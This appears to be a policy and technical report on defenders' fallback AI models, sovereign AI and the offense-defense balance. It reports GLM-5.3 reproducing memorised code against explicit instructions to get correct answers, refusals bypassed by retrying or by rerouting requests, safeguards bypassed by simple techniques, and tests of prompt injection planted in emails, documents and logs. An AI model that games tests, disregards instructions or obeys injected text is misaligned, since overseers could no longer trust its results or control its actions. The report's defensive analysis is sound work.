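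These security tests measure how well a model attacks, so the gap for reading logs or sorting alerts could differ. The gap may also be wider on a team's own work than on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test or accidentally train on its questions.

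*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on a public programming test (75% against 87%) and by 19 points on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language (42% against 61%). A SOC's past incidents can also serve as a private test.

Limited hardware widens the gap further. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the best models at each hardware size in September, using another Artificial Analysis index. The best open-weight model trailed the leading hosted model by three points, the best that fits on one server by ten, and the best that fits on a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) by 23. A team should therefore look at the gap for the model it can run, which may be much larger than the gap for the best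 open-weight model.

### Is a weaker model good enough?

A model six months behind can still do whatever a SOC's hosted model did well six months ago. Much of that work is fairly easy, like explaining an unfamiliar command. In the best real example, Hugging Face's team investigated an attack by using GLM-5.2 to analyze the logs.

People also cite curl, an open-source tool for transferring data that runs on more than 30 billion devices. Anthropic's restricted Mythos model scanned its code, and curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reviewed the report and announced on May 11 that the model had found one flaw that deserved a formal disclosure. In June, curl fixed 18 more. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security company AISLE found six of them, more than any other security organization. In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos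 and OpenAI's Codex Security had found nothing more. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort) reports that AISLE found another six flaws within days.

This is good evidence that access to the most restricted model isn't the only way to find serious flaws. It is much weaker evidence that a SOC could download an open-weight model and get the same results. AISLE sells a complete system that searches code and checks what it finds, while a SOC that downloads a model gets only the model. The comparison also wasn't controlled, since Mythos scanned curl first and AISLE and others looked later. A count of flaws leaves out how serious they were, how many false reports people had to read, and what each search cost. AISLE also has an interest in publicizing the result, though it says curl's developers now use its tool on their own code, which suggests they find it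 useful.

Open-source code raises another problem because models may have seen it in training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. The model may do worse on a company's private code, which it has never seen.

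A weaker model falls furthest behind on the hardest work. CAISI gave models 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome and scored how far each model got toward a working exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 38% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%. A team that uses a model to prove that a flaw is dangerous, or to check that a patch stops an attack, would notice that difference, but an analyst who wants a summary of a login record probably would not.

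The hypothetical SOC described earlier needs a substitute that can correctly close at least 68% of its alerts. This standard is more useful than any benchmark score, and the team can test a substitute against it using its own past alerts.

### Open-weight models can refuse too

No provider's classifier screens requests to a model on the team's own machines, but the model's training may still lead it to refuse. Cisco Talos calls GLM-5.2 "unconstrained", which is an exaggeration. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI sent it, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that lacked such wording. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI likewise reports no refusals of its offensive security tasks. The wording of the request seems to matter a great deal, which should help responders, since their requests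 rarely state a malicious purpose.

DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks. Most of the refusals involved reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), which malware analysts do every day. AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times, so an automated tool needs to be programmed to retry.

A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The previous Kimi scored 33%.

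Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot aimed to reduce the model's ability to write working exploits. For a defender, this differs from a refusal because rewording a request won't bring out knowledge that the model lacks. The change probably has little effect on log analysis and more on testing patches, but Moonshot's figures cover only attacks. A SOC considering Kimi should try it on both kinds of work.

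### Where to run the model

Talos describes four arrangements, and each protects against different losses.

| Arrangement | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own hardware | Provider blocks, outages and withdrawal | High initial cost, and it needs skilled staff |
| Rented private capacity | Provider blocks and withdrawal of the main model | The rental company can fail, run out of machines or cut off the customer |
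| A gateway that reroutes refused requests | Defensive refusals, and outages if the team sets it up for them | It can miss vague answers, and it still needs a second model |
| A model shared by a sector | The same losses, for organizations that can't afford their own | Members have to agree on rules and may all need it at once |

Owning the hardware gives a team the most control. Talos warns that GPUs can take months to arrive, so a team can't wait for a government order before buying them. The machines also need protection from attackers, because an intruder who controls the company's network could switch them off or read analysts' queries.

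Under the second arrangement, a company such as Baseten, Together AI, Amazon or Microsoft supplies the machines and the customer chooses the model. This suits teams without hardware specialists. The contract should specify dedicated machines. Talos notes that shared ones can bring back the filters and data-sharing concerns the team was trying to avoid. It also makes sense to rent from a company that doesn't run the team's main model, because one cloud failure could otherwise take down both.

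The cheapest first step is a gateway that sends everyday requests to the hosted model and passes refused ones to a model the team controls. Talos promises "a guaranteed response", but a gateway that checks only for error codes will accept polite, useless advice as an answer. Analysts therefore need a button to send the question to the second model themselves. The team should also decide which incident data goes straight to its own model.

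Talos considers the shared model the most speculative idea. Many industries already have groups that exchange warnings about attacks, and such a group could pay for a model together. Twenty hospitals, for example, could share a server that none of them could justify buying alone. The others would hardly notice if one hospital used it for five hours, but if an attack hit all twenty and each needed five hours, the last would wait almost four days. The members would have to agree beforehand on who goes first, which could be the hardest part.

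For most mid-sized teams, a reasonable combination is a gateway, a large model on rented machines that the team has already tested, and a small model on its own hardware for the most sensitive material. A team that can afford only one of these should choose the rented model, provided the team practices starting it.

### Hardware and cost

A model's memory needs determine what hardware can run it. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a billion parameters take up about one gigabyte (GB). Compressing them to 4 bits each halves that, usually with some loss of quality. The machine also needs memory for the text it is processing.

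GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters, according to BD Brain Drip. If GLM-5.2 is about the same size, it would need about 744 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 on rented Nvidia GPUs, including the H200, which has 141 GB of memory. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, which would be enough. GLM-5 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters to produce each word, which makes it faster, but all 744 billion still have to be in memory.

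GLM-5.3 is newer than GLM-5.2 and needs much less hardware. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so four H200s are enough. A team choosing today has little reason to prefer GLM-5.2 unless it has already tested that model thoroughly. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the general rankings but is far bigger. Its predecessor has 2.8 trillion parameters, The Stack reports, and a model of that size would not fit on an eight-H200 server even at 4 bits.

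The prices below are round assumptions for comparison, not quotations. They are based on an H200 costing $40,000 to buy, including its share of a server, or $4 an hour to rent.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware | To buy | To rent, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, GLM-5.2 class (about 744 billion parameters, 8-bit) | 744 GB | Eight H200s | $320,000 | $32 |
| GLM-5.3 (320 billion, 8-bit) | 320 GB | Four H200s | $160,000 | $16 |
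| Small (30 billion, 4-bit) | 15 GB | One 24 GB graphics card in a workstation | $5,000 | $1 |

At these prices, buying the large server costs as much as renting it for 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of continuous use. A fallback model normally runs far less than that. One five-day incident a year plus a monthly eight-hour drill comes to 216 hours, or about $7,000 in rent. Buying makes more sense if the team also uses the model for everyday work.

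The low rental figure applies only if a machine is available when the team needs one. If a popular hosted model disappears, thousands of other customers may try to rent the same GPUs at the same time. Reserving a server all year avoids this problem but costs about $280,000, nearly as much as buying one.

Staff may cost more than the machines. Mozilla reported a survey of 1,411 developers in which 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance, and 23% named the complexity of running them. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but these answers fit the rest of the evidence.

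Many companies also offer open-weight models through an API at low prices. AISI calculated that a long test run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at its developer's advertised price, compared with $85 with Claude Opus. One of these companies can be a useful second provider, but the model is still hosted, so the provider can cut off access.

### How long would an investigation take?

An illustrative calculation shows what one server could do in an incident the size of Hugging Face's. Suppose there are 17,600 log entries, each 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the server reads 2,000 tokens a second:

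17,600 × 2,000 / 2,000 = 17,600 seconds ≈ 4.9 hours

At $32 an hour, that costs about $160. The model also has to write about each entry, which adds about two hours if it writes 200 tokens per entry at a total of 500 tokens a second. Investigators rarely read everything only once, and three complete passes would take about 21 hours. All of these speeds are assumptions. They depend on the model, the hardware and how many requests run together, so a team should measure its own.

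Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, which accepts an unusually large one million tokens per request, would need at least 36 requests to process the 35 million tokens in this example. Filling each request to the limit is also risky, because an open-weight model may overlook the one entry that matters if it gets too much at once. Mozilla lists scores of 41% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens.

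Smaller batches help. With 50 entries in each request, the server would process 352 batches and then combine the notes. It will miss some connections between distant events, so analysts should also search the whole log for every account, address and file name that the model flags.

The small model might process 500 tokens a second on its one graphics card, so a single pass would take about 20 hours. It is better suited to explaining individual commands, or to sorting entries so that people or a larger model can start with the suspicious ones.

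### Getting a fallback model ready

The team should download the model well in advance and keep a copy in offline storage. At one gigabit per second, downloading 744 GB takes at least 1.7 hours, which exceeds a one-hour recovery objective for a live investigation. The download site may also be down or under attack, as Hugging Face was in July.

The team should download model files from the developer's own account, because anyone can upload an altered copy with a similar name. Developers and download sites often publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. A matching checksum shows that the download is the file the developer published, but not that the model is trustworthy. Some older file formats can run hidden programs when they load, so the team should use a format that holds only the weights (commonly safetensors) and read any extra code that comes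 with the model before running it.

The team should then test the fallback model on its own past incidents. It can reuse the refusal test and the about 50 solved cases it already keeps for its hosted model, adding some long, messy logs. The tests should run the fallback in the exact form the team will use in an emergency, since a compressed version may behave differently from the original. The plan should name a person or an outside firm to handle any work the fallback does badly.

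The machine should have no route to the internet and should accept connections only from the analysts' computers. Its accounts should be separate from the company's normal sign-in system, which an intruder may control. Isolation also limits the damage if the model follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the logs, for example in a file name or a web request.

CAISI tested whether models would follow instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. Publicly known attacks never worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks tailored to the model were more successful, though it seemed to resist longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American hosted ones. A SOC could plant a harmless instruction in a test log to see whether its own setup follows it.

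At first the model should have no tools, and analysts can paste in what they want it to read. The next step is read-only permission to search logs. Anything that changes a system should wait for a person's approval. Written instructions aren't enough. Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to get correct answers. If a model must not isolate machines, its account should not have permission to do so.

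The team should log every prompt, answer and tool action, along with the model version, because without a provider nobody else has a record of what happened. The team should store these logs where neither the model nor its users can change them.

Rehearsals should start with the machine off. Someone on an ordinary shift, preferably not the person who built the system, then starts the model, runs a few old cases and records how long it took. A monthly drill is enough to find expired passwords and missing instructions. The software that runs the model needs security updates as promptly as software on any other server. The model can change less often, perhaps twice a year, and the old version should stay in storage until the new one has passed the same tests.

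### Should defenders use Chinese models?

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which worries many Western security teams, partly because of where their data might go. Using a Chinese company's API sends a team's prompts to that company, but running the downloaded model on an isolated machine does not, because the weights can't send data by themselves.

Hidden behavior is harder to rule out, because a team's tests could miss a planted trigger in a downloaded model just as they could in a hosted one. Nobody appears to have published evidence of deliberate sabotage in a leading Chinese model. But in November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than a deliberate trap,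 though the insecure code is just as bad for someone relying on it in either case.

Censorship seems less important for most security work. CAISI found that an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. A SOC that investigates state-sponsored attacks can test for this itself by giving the model the same evidence several times, changing only the country that the evidence points to, and seeing whether the conclusions change.

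The obvious alternative is an American model such as Amazon Ergo, which is about three months behind Kimi on Raschka's general index. A SOC may well accept that gap to avoid the political and legal questions. It should still test Ergo on security work, since a general score may not carry over. A model's country of origin doesn't prove that it is safe, so the same isolation and permissions make sense for both models.

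Defenders can also compare the answers of two models from different countries, as in the recheck after a compromise. This costs more, but it makes a deliberate blind spot in one model much less useful to an attacker.

The law on open-weight models could change. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning them over the summer and decided against it. A ban wouldn't stop a downloaded copy from running, but it could make using that copy illegal. Government contractors may already face stricter rules, so they should have their lawyers approve the fallback model in advance and keep ready a second model that no proposed ban would cover.

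### Who should set the limits?

A permissive model helps attackers as well as defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and they acknowledge that the model can also help defenders. Z.ai emphasizes that benefit more strongly. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company wants open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced tools, instead of leaving control to a few providers.

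As a precaution, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once the weights were out, it could not enforce limits because, as AISI points out, people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

Defenders don't decide whether a model's weights are released. Once the weights are public, a SOC that runs a private copy adds very little to what attackers can already do, since they can download the same file. The extra risk is inside the organization, where a dishonest employee or an intruder might get to use a capable hacking assistant located close to logs full of passwords.

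Talos argues that the organization should control its own safeguards, which seems right for a team's private use. The organization knows who its analysts are and which systems they may examine, while a provider has to guess this from text. But providers also employ people to look for misuse and can spot patterns across many customers. A SOC that takes over the provider's role has to do some of that work itself.

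In practice, this means only named analysts can use the model, a second person approves any request for a working exploit, and someone outside the SOC reviews a sample of the logs each month. The head of security should settle these rules before an incident, since a team under attack will be tempted to drop whatever slows it down. A small company with nobody to review the logs may be better off using a modest local model to explain commands and summarize records, and having an outside response firm handle the rest.

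## Would sovereign AI protect defenders from losing access?

Most hospitals and small utilities will never run a large model themselves, but their governments could arrange for someone in the country to run one for them. Sovereign AI is AI capacity that a country, or a group of countries, controls and outsiders cannot switch off. Politicians and cloud companies also use the phrase for much weaker arrangements, some of which would not have helped a defender in June 2026.

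### What a country can control

A provider may call its cloud service sovereign because it stores data or runs the model inside the country. Neither gives the country control over the model. The table compares five things a country might control with the four kinds of loss.

| What the country controls | Refusal | Outage | Withdrawal | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data is stored | No help | No help | The team keeps its records but loses the model | Little help, since thieves can reach data anywhere |
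| Where the model runs | No help | Helps if the fault is abroad | No help | Little help |
| Who can switch the service off | Helps only if the local operator sets looser filters | Adds a separate supplier | Stops foreign orders, but not orders from the home government | Gives attackers a different target |
| Who holds the weights | Removes the provider's filters, but not refusals the model learned in training | Lets someone restart the model elsewhere | Protects the version already held | Allows a clean reinstall, but can't rule out hidden triggers |
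| Who makes the chips | No help | Helps replace broken machines | Protects future supply | Removes one way to tamper with hardware |

Suppose a hospital in Lyon had been using Claude Fable 5 through an American cloud company's data center in Frankfurt, with its files also stored in Germany. On June 12 the US order would still have ended the hospital's access, because Anthropic had to stop serving foreigners wherever the servers were. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, reaches the same conclusion about hosting on French soil. The council thinks hosting in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not stop a shutdown.

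A European company running the data center wouldn't necessarily change this. If it held a licensed copy of the model, it would be physically able to keep running it, but it might break its contract and US export law, and lose its supply of American chips and software. The hospital is safer if a local operator has both a copy of the weights and a lasting legal right to run them. Providers of the leading hosted models rarely offer both, while many open-weight models come with both for free.

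Chips are the hardest layer to replace, but they matter least during an incident. An embargo would stop new deliveries, but installed chips would keep working, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. A shortage would hurt over several years, as machines wore out and newer models needed more memory. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* describes an imagined future in which Washington rations Europe's computing power. Rationing would be a serious problem for an economy, but a SOC with a working server would have time to adapt.

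### Why governments want it

The June order made an old worry about relying on AI controlled by others into a political cause. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports the reactions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can switch off infrastructure they control. In Britain, Al Carns, a member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national security. The European Commission's first response was milder. Its spokesperson said such measures must not discriminate against partners, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*.

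Reactions from Asian governments are harder to find. AI sovereignty had already been a main topic at a summit in New Delhi in February, where delegates discussed a coalition of "middle powers". But at the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chips and AI that already included Japan and South Korea, so a government's interest in sovereignty doesn't rule out further reliance on American technology.

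Some of the European alarm was overdone. *The Anthropic episode*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order was probably a clumsy safety measure and not an attack on Europe, since Americans lost the models too. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026), an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, expected little short-term harm because other models could do most of the same work and European public services did not yet depend deeply on American AI.

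Defenders will probably face further restrictions on hosted AI, which is a better argument for sovereign AI than anything that happened in June. In a report to the European Parliament that month, the Commission warned that dependence on foreign cloud and AI services would "carry risks to service continuity" (quoted in McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The Record reports that the US later imposed restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 too, then withdrew them.

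Defenders also have a particular reason to want the best models, because attackers may get models of similar strength. In July the Commission summarized the views of more than 100 experts in *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), and the experts called models behind the frontier an "imperfect substitute" for the leading ones. By Shamir's account, the EU got access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model about two months after the first American organizations. Euronews (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access only after intense lobbying. When the June order cut off that access, Brussels had to negotiate with the White House, according to The Next Web. If a European company made a model as good as Mythos, European officials would at least decide who could use it.

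Shamir also argues that computing power would give Europe leverage. American AI companies are short of it, and in May Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for space in a competitor's data center. If Anthropic depended on European sites, the US government would have to weigh the damage to an American company before cutting Europe off. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* likewise recommends treating digital sovereignty as "leverage, not autarky".

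Leverage might prevent some orders, but a defender shouldn't rely on it. The June order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the US government was already willing to do considerable damage to an American company. Leverage also works too slowly to help during an intrusion.

### What Europe has promised

The EU's largest current project is a plan to build seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centers, for about €30 billion. About €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). Four sites would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each, and three would have at least 100,000 each (Open Future, 2026, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*). That makes at least 600,000 chips, almost all of which will presumably be American.

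Much of the money is not yet certain. Open Future counts about €1 billion in firm EU funding, which member states are expected to match. Anything more depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments have not yet agreed. The schedule has also slipped. In November EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, extended one of its two deadlines for gigafactory bids to February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The other deadline passed on December 3. Construction is due to begin in 2027 at the earliest, so defenders can't count on a gigafactory in next year's plans.

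In late November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, proposed the bigger goal of raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026). The Commission has promised only to review his blueprint. A group of prominent economists and officials had set the same target in September, and *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts Europe's current share of AI data center capacity at about 5%.

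To triple its share of world capacity, Europe would have to much more than triple its own capacity. If world capacity today is 100 units, Europe has 5. If the world total quadruples by 2030, Europe would need 60 units, twelve times what it has now. If the gigafactories doubled Europe's capacity to 10 units and nobody else in Europe built anything, its share would fall to 2.5%. Private companies will build more, but the target is far beyond what has been funded.

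### Which national models exist

The French company Mistral is Europe's strongest AI developer. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief*, 33 models worldwide had been trained by June 2025 with at least roughly as much computing power as the original GPT-4. Mistral trained two of them, the only European models in the group. McNeil and Nolan both report that Mistral has fallen behind its American rivals, and McNeil reports that it also trails Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

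That may still be good enough for a fallback. In December 2025 Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters and would fit on the same kind of eight-GPU server as GLM-5.2. A European team that can't use Chinese models could test it alongside newer American ones.

Other national models are smaller or at an earlier stage. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and performs roughly like Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024, which is probably enough to explain a command but not to lead an investigation. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models and asked for at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones. Singapore chose a cheaper option that November and adapted Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba,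 to Southeast Asian languages. Alibaba can't withdraw the copy Singapore already has, though Singapore inherits any flaws in it.

The EU is also backing EUROPA, a consortium that is to build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages. Nobody appears to have published results for any of these models on security tests like AISI's. Until someone does, a SOC can infer very little from a model's national label about whether it can read an intruder's code.

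### What sovereignty would cost, and what it would not fix

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates that building frontier AI in Europe would take "hundreds of billions" of euros. The Commission thinks not building it could cost even more. It may be right, but that claim is about the whole economy, and money alone may not be enough. Shamir noted in June that Meta would invest $125 billion this year without matching OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. That is more than three times the budget for all seven gigafactories. In some cases, European data centers also pay two or three times as much for electricity as American and Chinese ones, according to the Commission report that McNeil cites.

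Keeping a country's SOCs running through a nineteen-day withdrawal wouldn't justify spending that much. A country could give 50 organizations their own eight-GPU servers so that they could all investigate attacks at the same time. At the $320,000 per server assumed earlier, the hardware would cost $16 million, or about 0.05% of the gigafactory budget. Staff and buildings would add to that, but the total would still be a tiny share of the budget. A government may still have good economic or military reasons to build a frontier model.

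Sovereign AI also doesn't stop defenders' own government from cutting off their access. American defenders lost access to Fable on June 12 even though the United States has the most complete sovereign AI in the world, with American models, data centers and chip designers. In the EU, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to order providers to restrict, withdraw or recall models that break the AI Act's safety rules, whether those models are European or foreign.

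Defenders are still better off depending on their home government. It suffers directly when its own hospitals can't investigate a break-in, and local defenders can lobby it or take it to court. A European defender using an American model can lose access through a decision in Washington or Brussels. If the model is European and runs on machines already installed, access depends mainly on Brussels. Sovereign AI therefore reduces the risk of withdrawal but doesn't remove it.

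Sovereign AI may not reduce refusals. A European provider would have to manage the same risk of misuse, partly because the AI Act requires this for the most powerful models, and would probably use similar filters. Moving a whole country to one national model would also create concentration risk at home.

Governments can even reduce defenders' access to AI in the name of sovereignty. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that if the United States had already banned Chinese models, Hugging Face, an American company, could not have turned to GLM-5.2 in July. Sherman accepts that Chinese models carry real risks, but argues that a ban has drawbacks that may not be visible until an incident is under way. A government that wants to restrict foreign models could reduce those drawbacks by exempting isolated copies that defenders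 keep for emergencies.

European purchasing rules could have a milder version of the same effect. A proposed EU law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would create four levels of sovereignty and require higher ones for more sensitive public work. Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who leads a campaign for European technology, called the wider package of proposals "very feeble". A modest scope has advantages for defenders, because a ministry's SOC that had to use a weaker local model for everything would be worse off on most days than one that used the best available model and kept a local fallback.

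### Cheaper ways to keep access

Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models rather than try to match the largest American ones. Defenders can start with models that already exist. A national cybersecurity agency could download several open-weight models, test them on real incident data, and keep copies with working instructions for running them. Storage would cost almost nothing. The Commission's action plan encourages critical organizations to use open-source models for security, and by the end of 2026 ENISA is due to help set up a secure platform for testing AI on security work. Participants will arrange and pay for their own access to models. If ENISA published which downloadable models did well, hundreds of small teams would not have to repeat the tests.

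**Reserved computing.** A stored model still needs a machine to run on, and rented machines may be scarce in an emergency. The gigafactories could help because their public funding will come as advance purchases of computing time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes this as a joint purchase by the EU body and several member states. A government that buys time this way could ask for priority in an emergency.

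The reserve could be used for other work until defenders need it, because much of the work in these centers will be research and model training, which can usually pause for a few days and continue from the last saved point. One percent of a 75,000-chip site is 750 chips, enough for about 90 organizations to each run a large model. The contract would need to specify who can declare an emergency and how quickly the machines have to be free. Under the plan described earlier, a four-hour wait would be too long for a live investigation but fine for malware analysis.

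France has promised to order €100 million of computing capacity from any gigafactory built there, for public bodies including hospitals, according to Agence Europe. At the earlier rental price of $32 an hour, that money would rent about 400 eight-GPU servers for a year. France hasn't said that any of this capacity is for emergencies, but setting aside even one server in twenty would give French hospitals a useful reserve.

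**Promises of access.** The Commission and ENISA are writing a blueprint for how providers should give European organizations access to models with strong cybersecurity capabilities. It is due by the end of 2026 and should include a plan for how the EU would respond if a provider or foreign government withdraws a model. Such a plan would be useful, but the blueprint is guidance and creates no new duties for providers. The Commission is also considering buying access jointly, which might get better terms but would not override an export order.

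A treaty with the United States could, in principle, protect defenders from losing access. Shamir thinks European leaders could have negotiated guaranteed early access to advanced models. But trade agreements usually let each side make exceptions for national security, which was the reason Washington gave in June. A narrower promise might hold up better. Washington could agree with its allies in advance on a list of hospitals, power companies and national response teams that would stay connected when an order arrives. It used a similar list in June to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organizations. The list would cost very little, but it would fail if the provider couldn't separate listed customers from everyone else, so the two sides would have to test the arrangement.

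Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with allies such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Shamir suggests the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft several European governments bought together, as a model for joint purchasing. Companies are already combining across borders, as the Canadian AI developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha have done.

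Sharing sovereign AI among allies spreads the cost, but a partner can also cut off access, perhaps because it is under attack and needs the machines itself. Each member should therefore keep its own copy of any shared model's weights and enough hardware to run it at a basic level. The allies can then pool the expensive work of training the model and adding capacity during a crisis, without letting any one member cut off the others.

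### What suits a large, middle-sized or small country

A large country such as France, Germany or Japan has enough defenders to justify its own emergency reserve and enough money to support a domestic developer. The reserve should come first because it could be ready in months. If the government also pays for a national model, it should insist on published weights and tests on real security work, so that defenders can use the model even if it never catches up with the leading ones. The United States and China already have models and the machines to run them, so their defenders mainly need protection from their own governments' orders, such as a standing exemption for incident response.

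For a middle-sized country like the Netherlands or Sweden, building its own frontier model makes little sense. Twenty servers would cost $6.4 million at the earlier price and could serve the organizations that most need help during a bad week. The country could buy extra capacity with its neighbors. The Netherlands also has unusual leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the world's most advanced chip factories need. That leverage might help the country negotiate a place for its hospitals and utilities on an American access list, but using it as a threat would risk retaliation against ASML.

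In a small country such as Estonia, staff are likely to be harder to find than servers. Five servers would cost $1.6 million, but keeping one specialist on duty at all hours takes about five full-time employees. The national response team could run a single fallback service for hospitals, utilities and ministries, with staff on call at night, and arrange for help from two other countries, preferably ones that use different cloud companies. A small country can start with one server and a tested open-weight model. Even that would have given its responders a model to use on the evening of June 12.

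## Does dependence on a few providers favor attackers?

Fallback models and national reserves are worth paying for only if attackers gain something when defenders lose a hosted model. They clearly do in some cases, such as when an attacker with a private model faces a security operations center (SOC) that has just lost its hosted model and made no preparations. But there is little evidence for the common, broader claim that relying on a few providers gives attackers an overall advantage.

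### What the offense-defense balance is

The offense-defense balance describes how easy or cheap attacking is compared with defending. The idea comes from the study of war, where one measure is the ratio of spending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that this ratio can change as both sides spend more.

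Their model of software flaws shows how. Suppose a program has *N* unknown flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random, and the defender fixes everything it finds. On average, the attacker can still use this many:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

For a program with ten flaws, and with both sides searching equally hard:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
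|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

More searching for flaws helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same ones, but later it helps the defender, who by then has fixed nearly all of them. AI makes searching easier for both sides, so it could eventually favor defense, as long as programmers don't add new flaws faster than defenders remove old ones.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a defender's loss of a model could help an attacker. If both sides find eight flaws, the attacker can use 1.6. If the defender loses its tools and finds only two, the attacker can use 6.4, four times as many. The loss would have to be long to have this effect, because flaws the defender has already fixed stay fixed. The formula also assumes that finding a flaw is the same as fixing it, but by late May Anthropic knew of patches for very few of the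 flaws it had disclosed to open-source projects.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender does better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. This is a point in favor of concentration, because if everyone searches with the same two or three models, defenders who search first can fix many of the flaws attackers would have found.

Later work on AI reaches less clear-cut conclusions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and concludes that the subject has too many parts for one answer. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that more investment helps only the defenders who make it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that well-resourced defenders may gain from AI while other organizations fall further behind. The average balance across all defenders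 may therefore have little bearing on a small hospital.

### The older argument about uniform software

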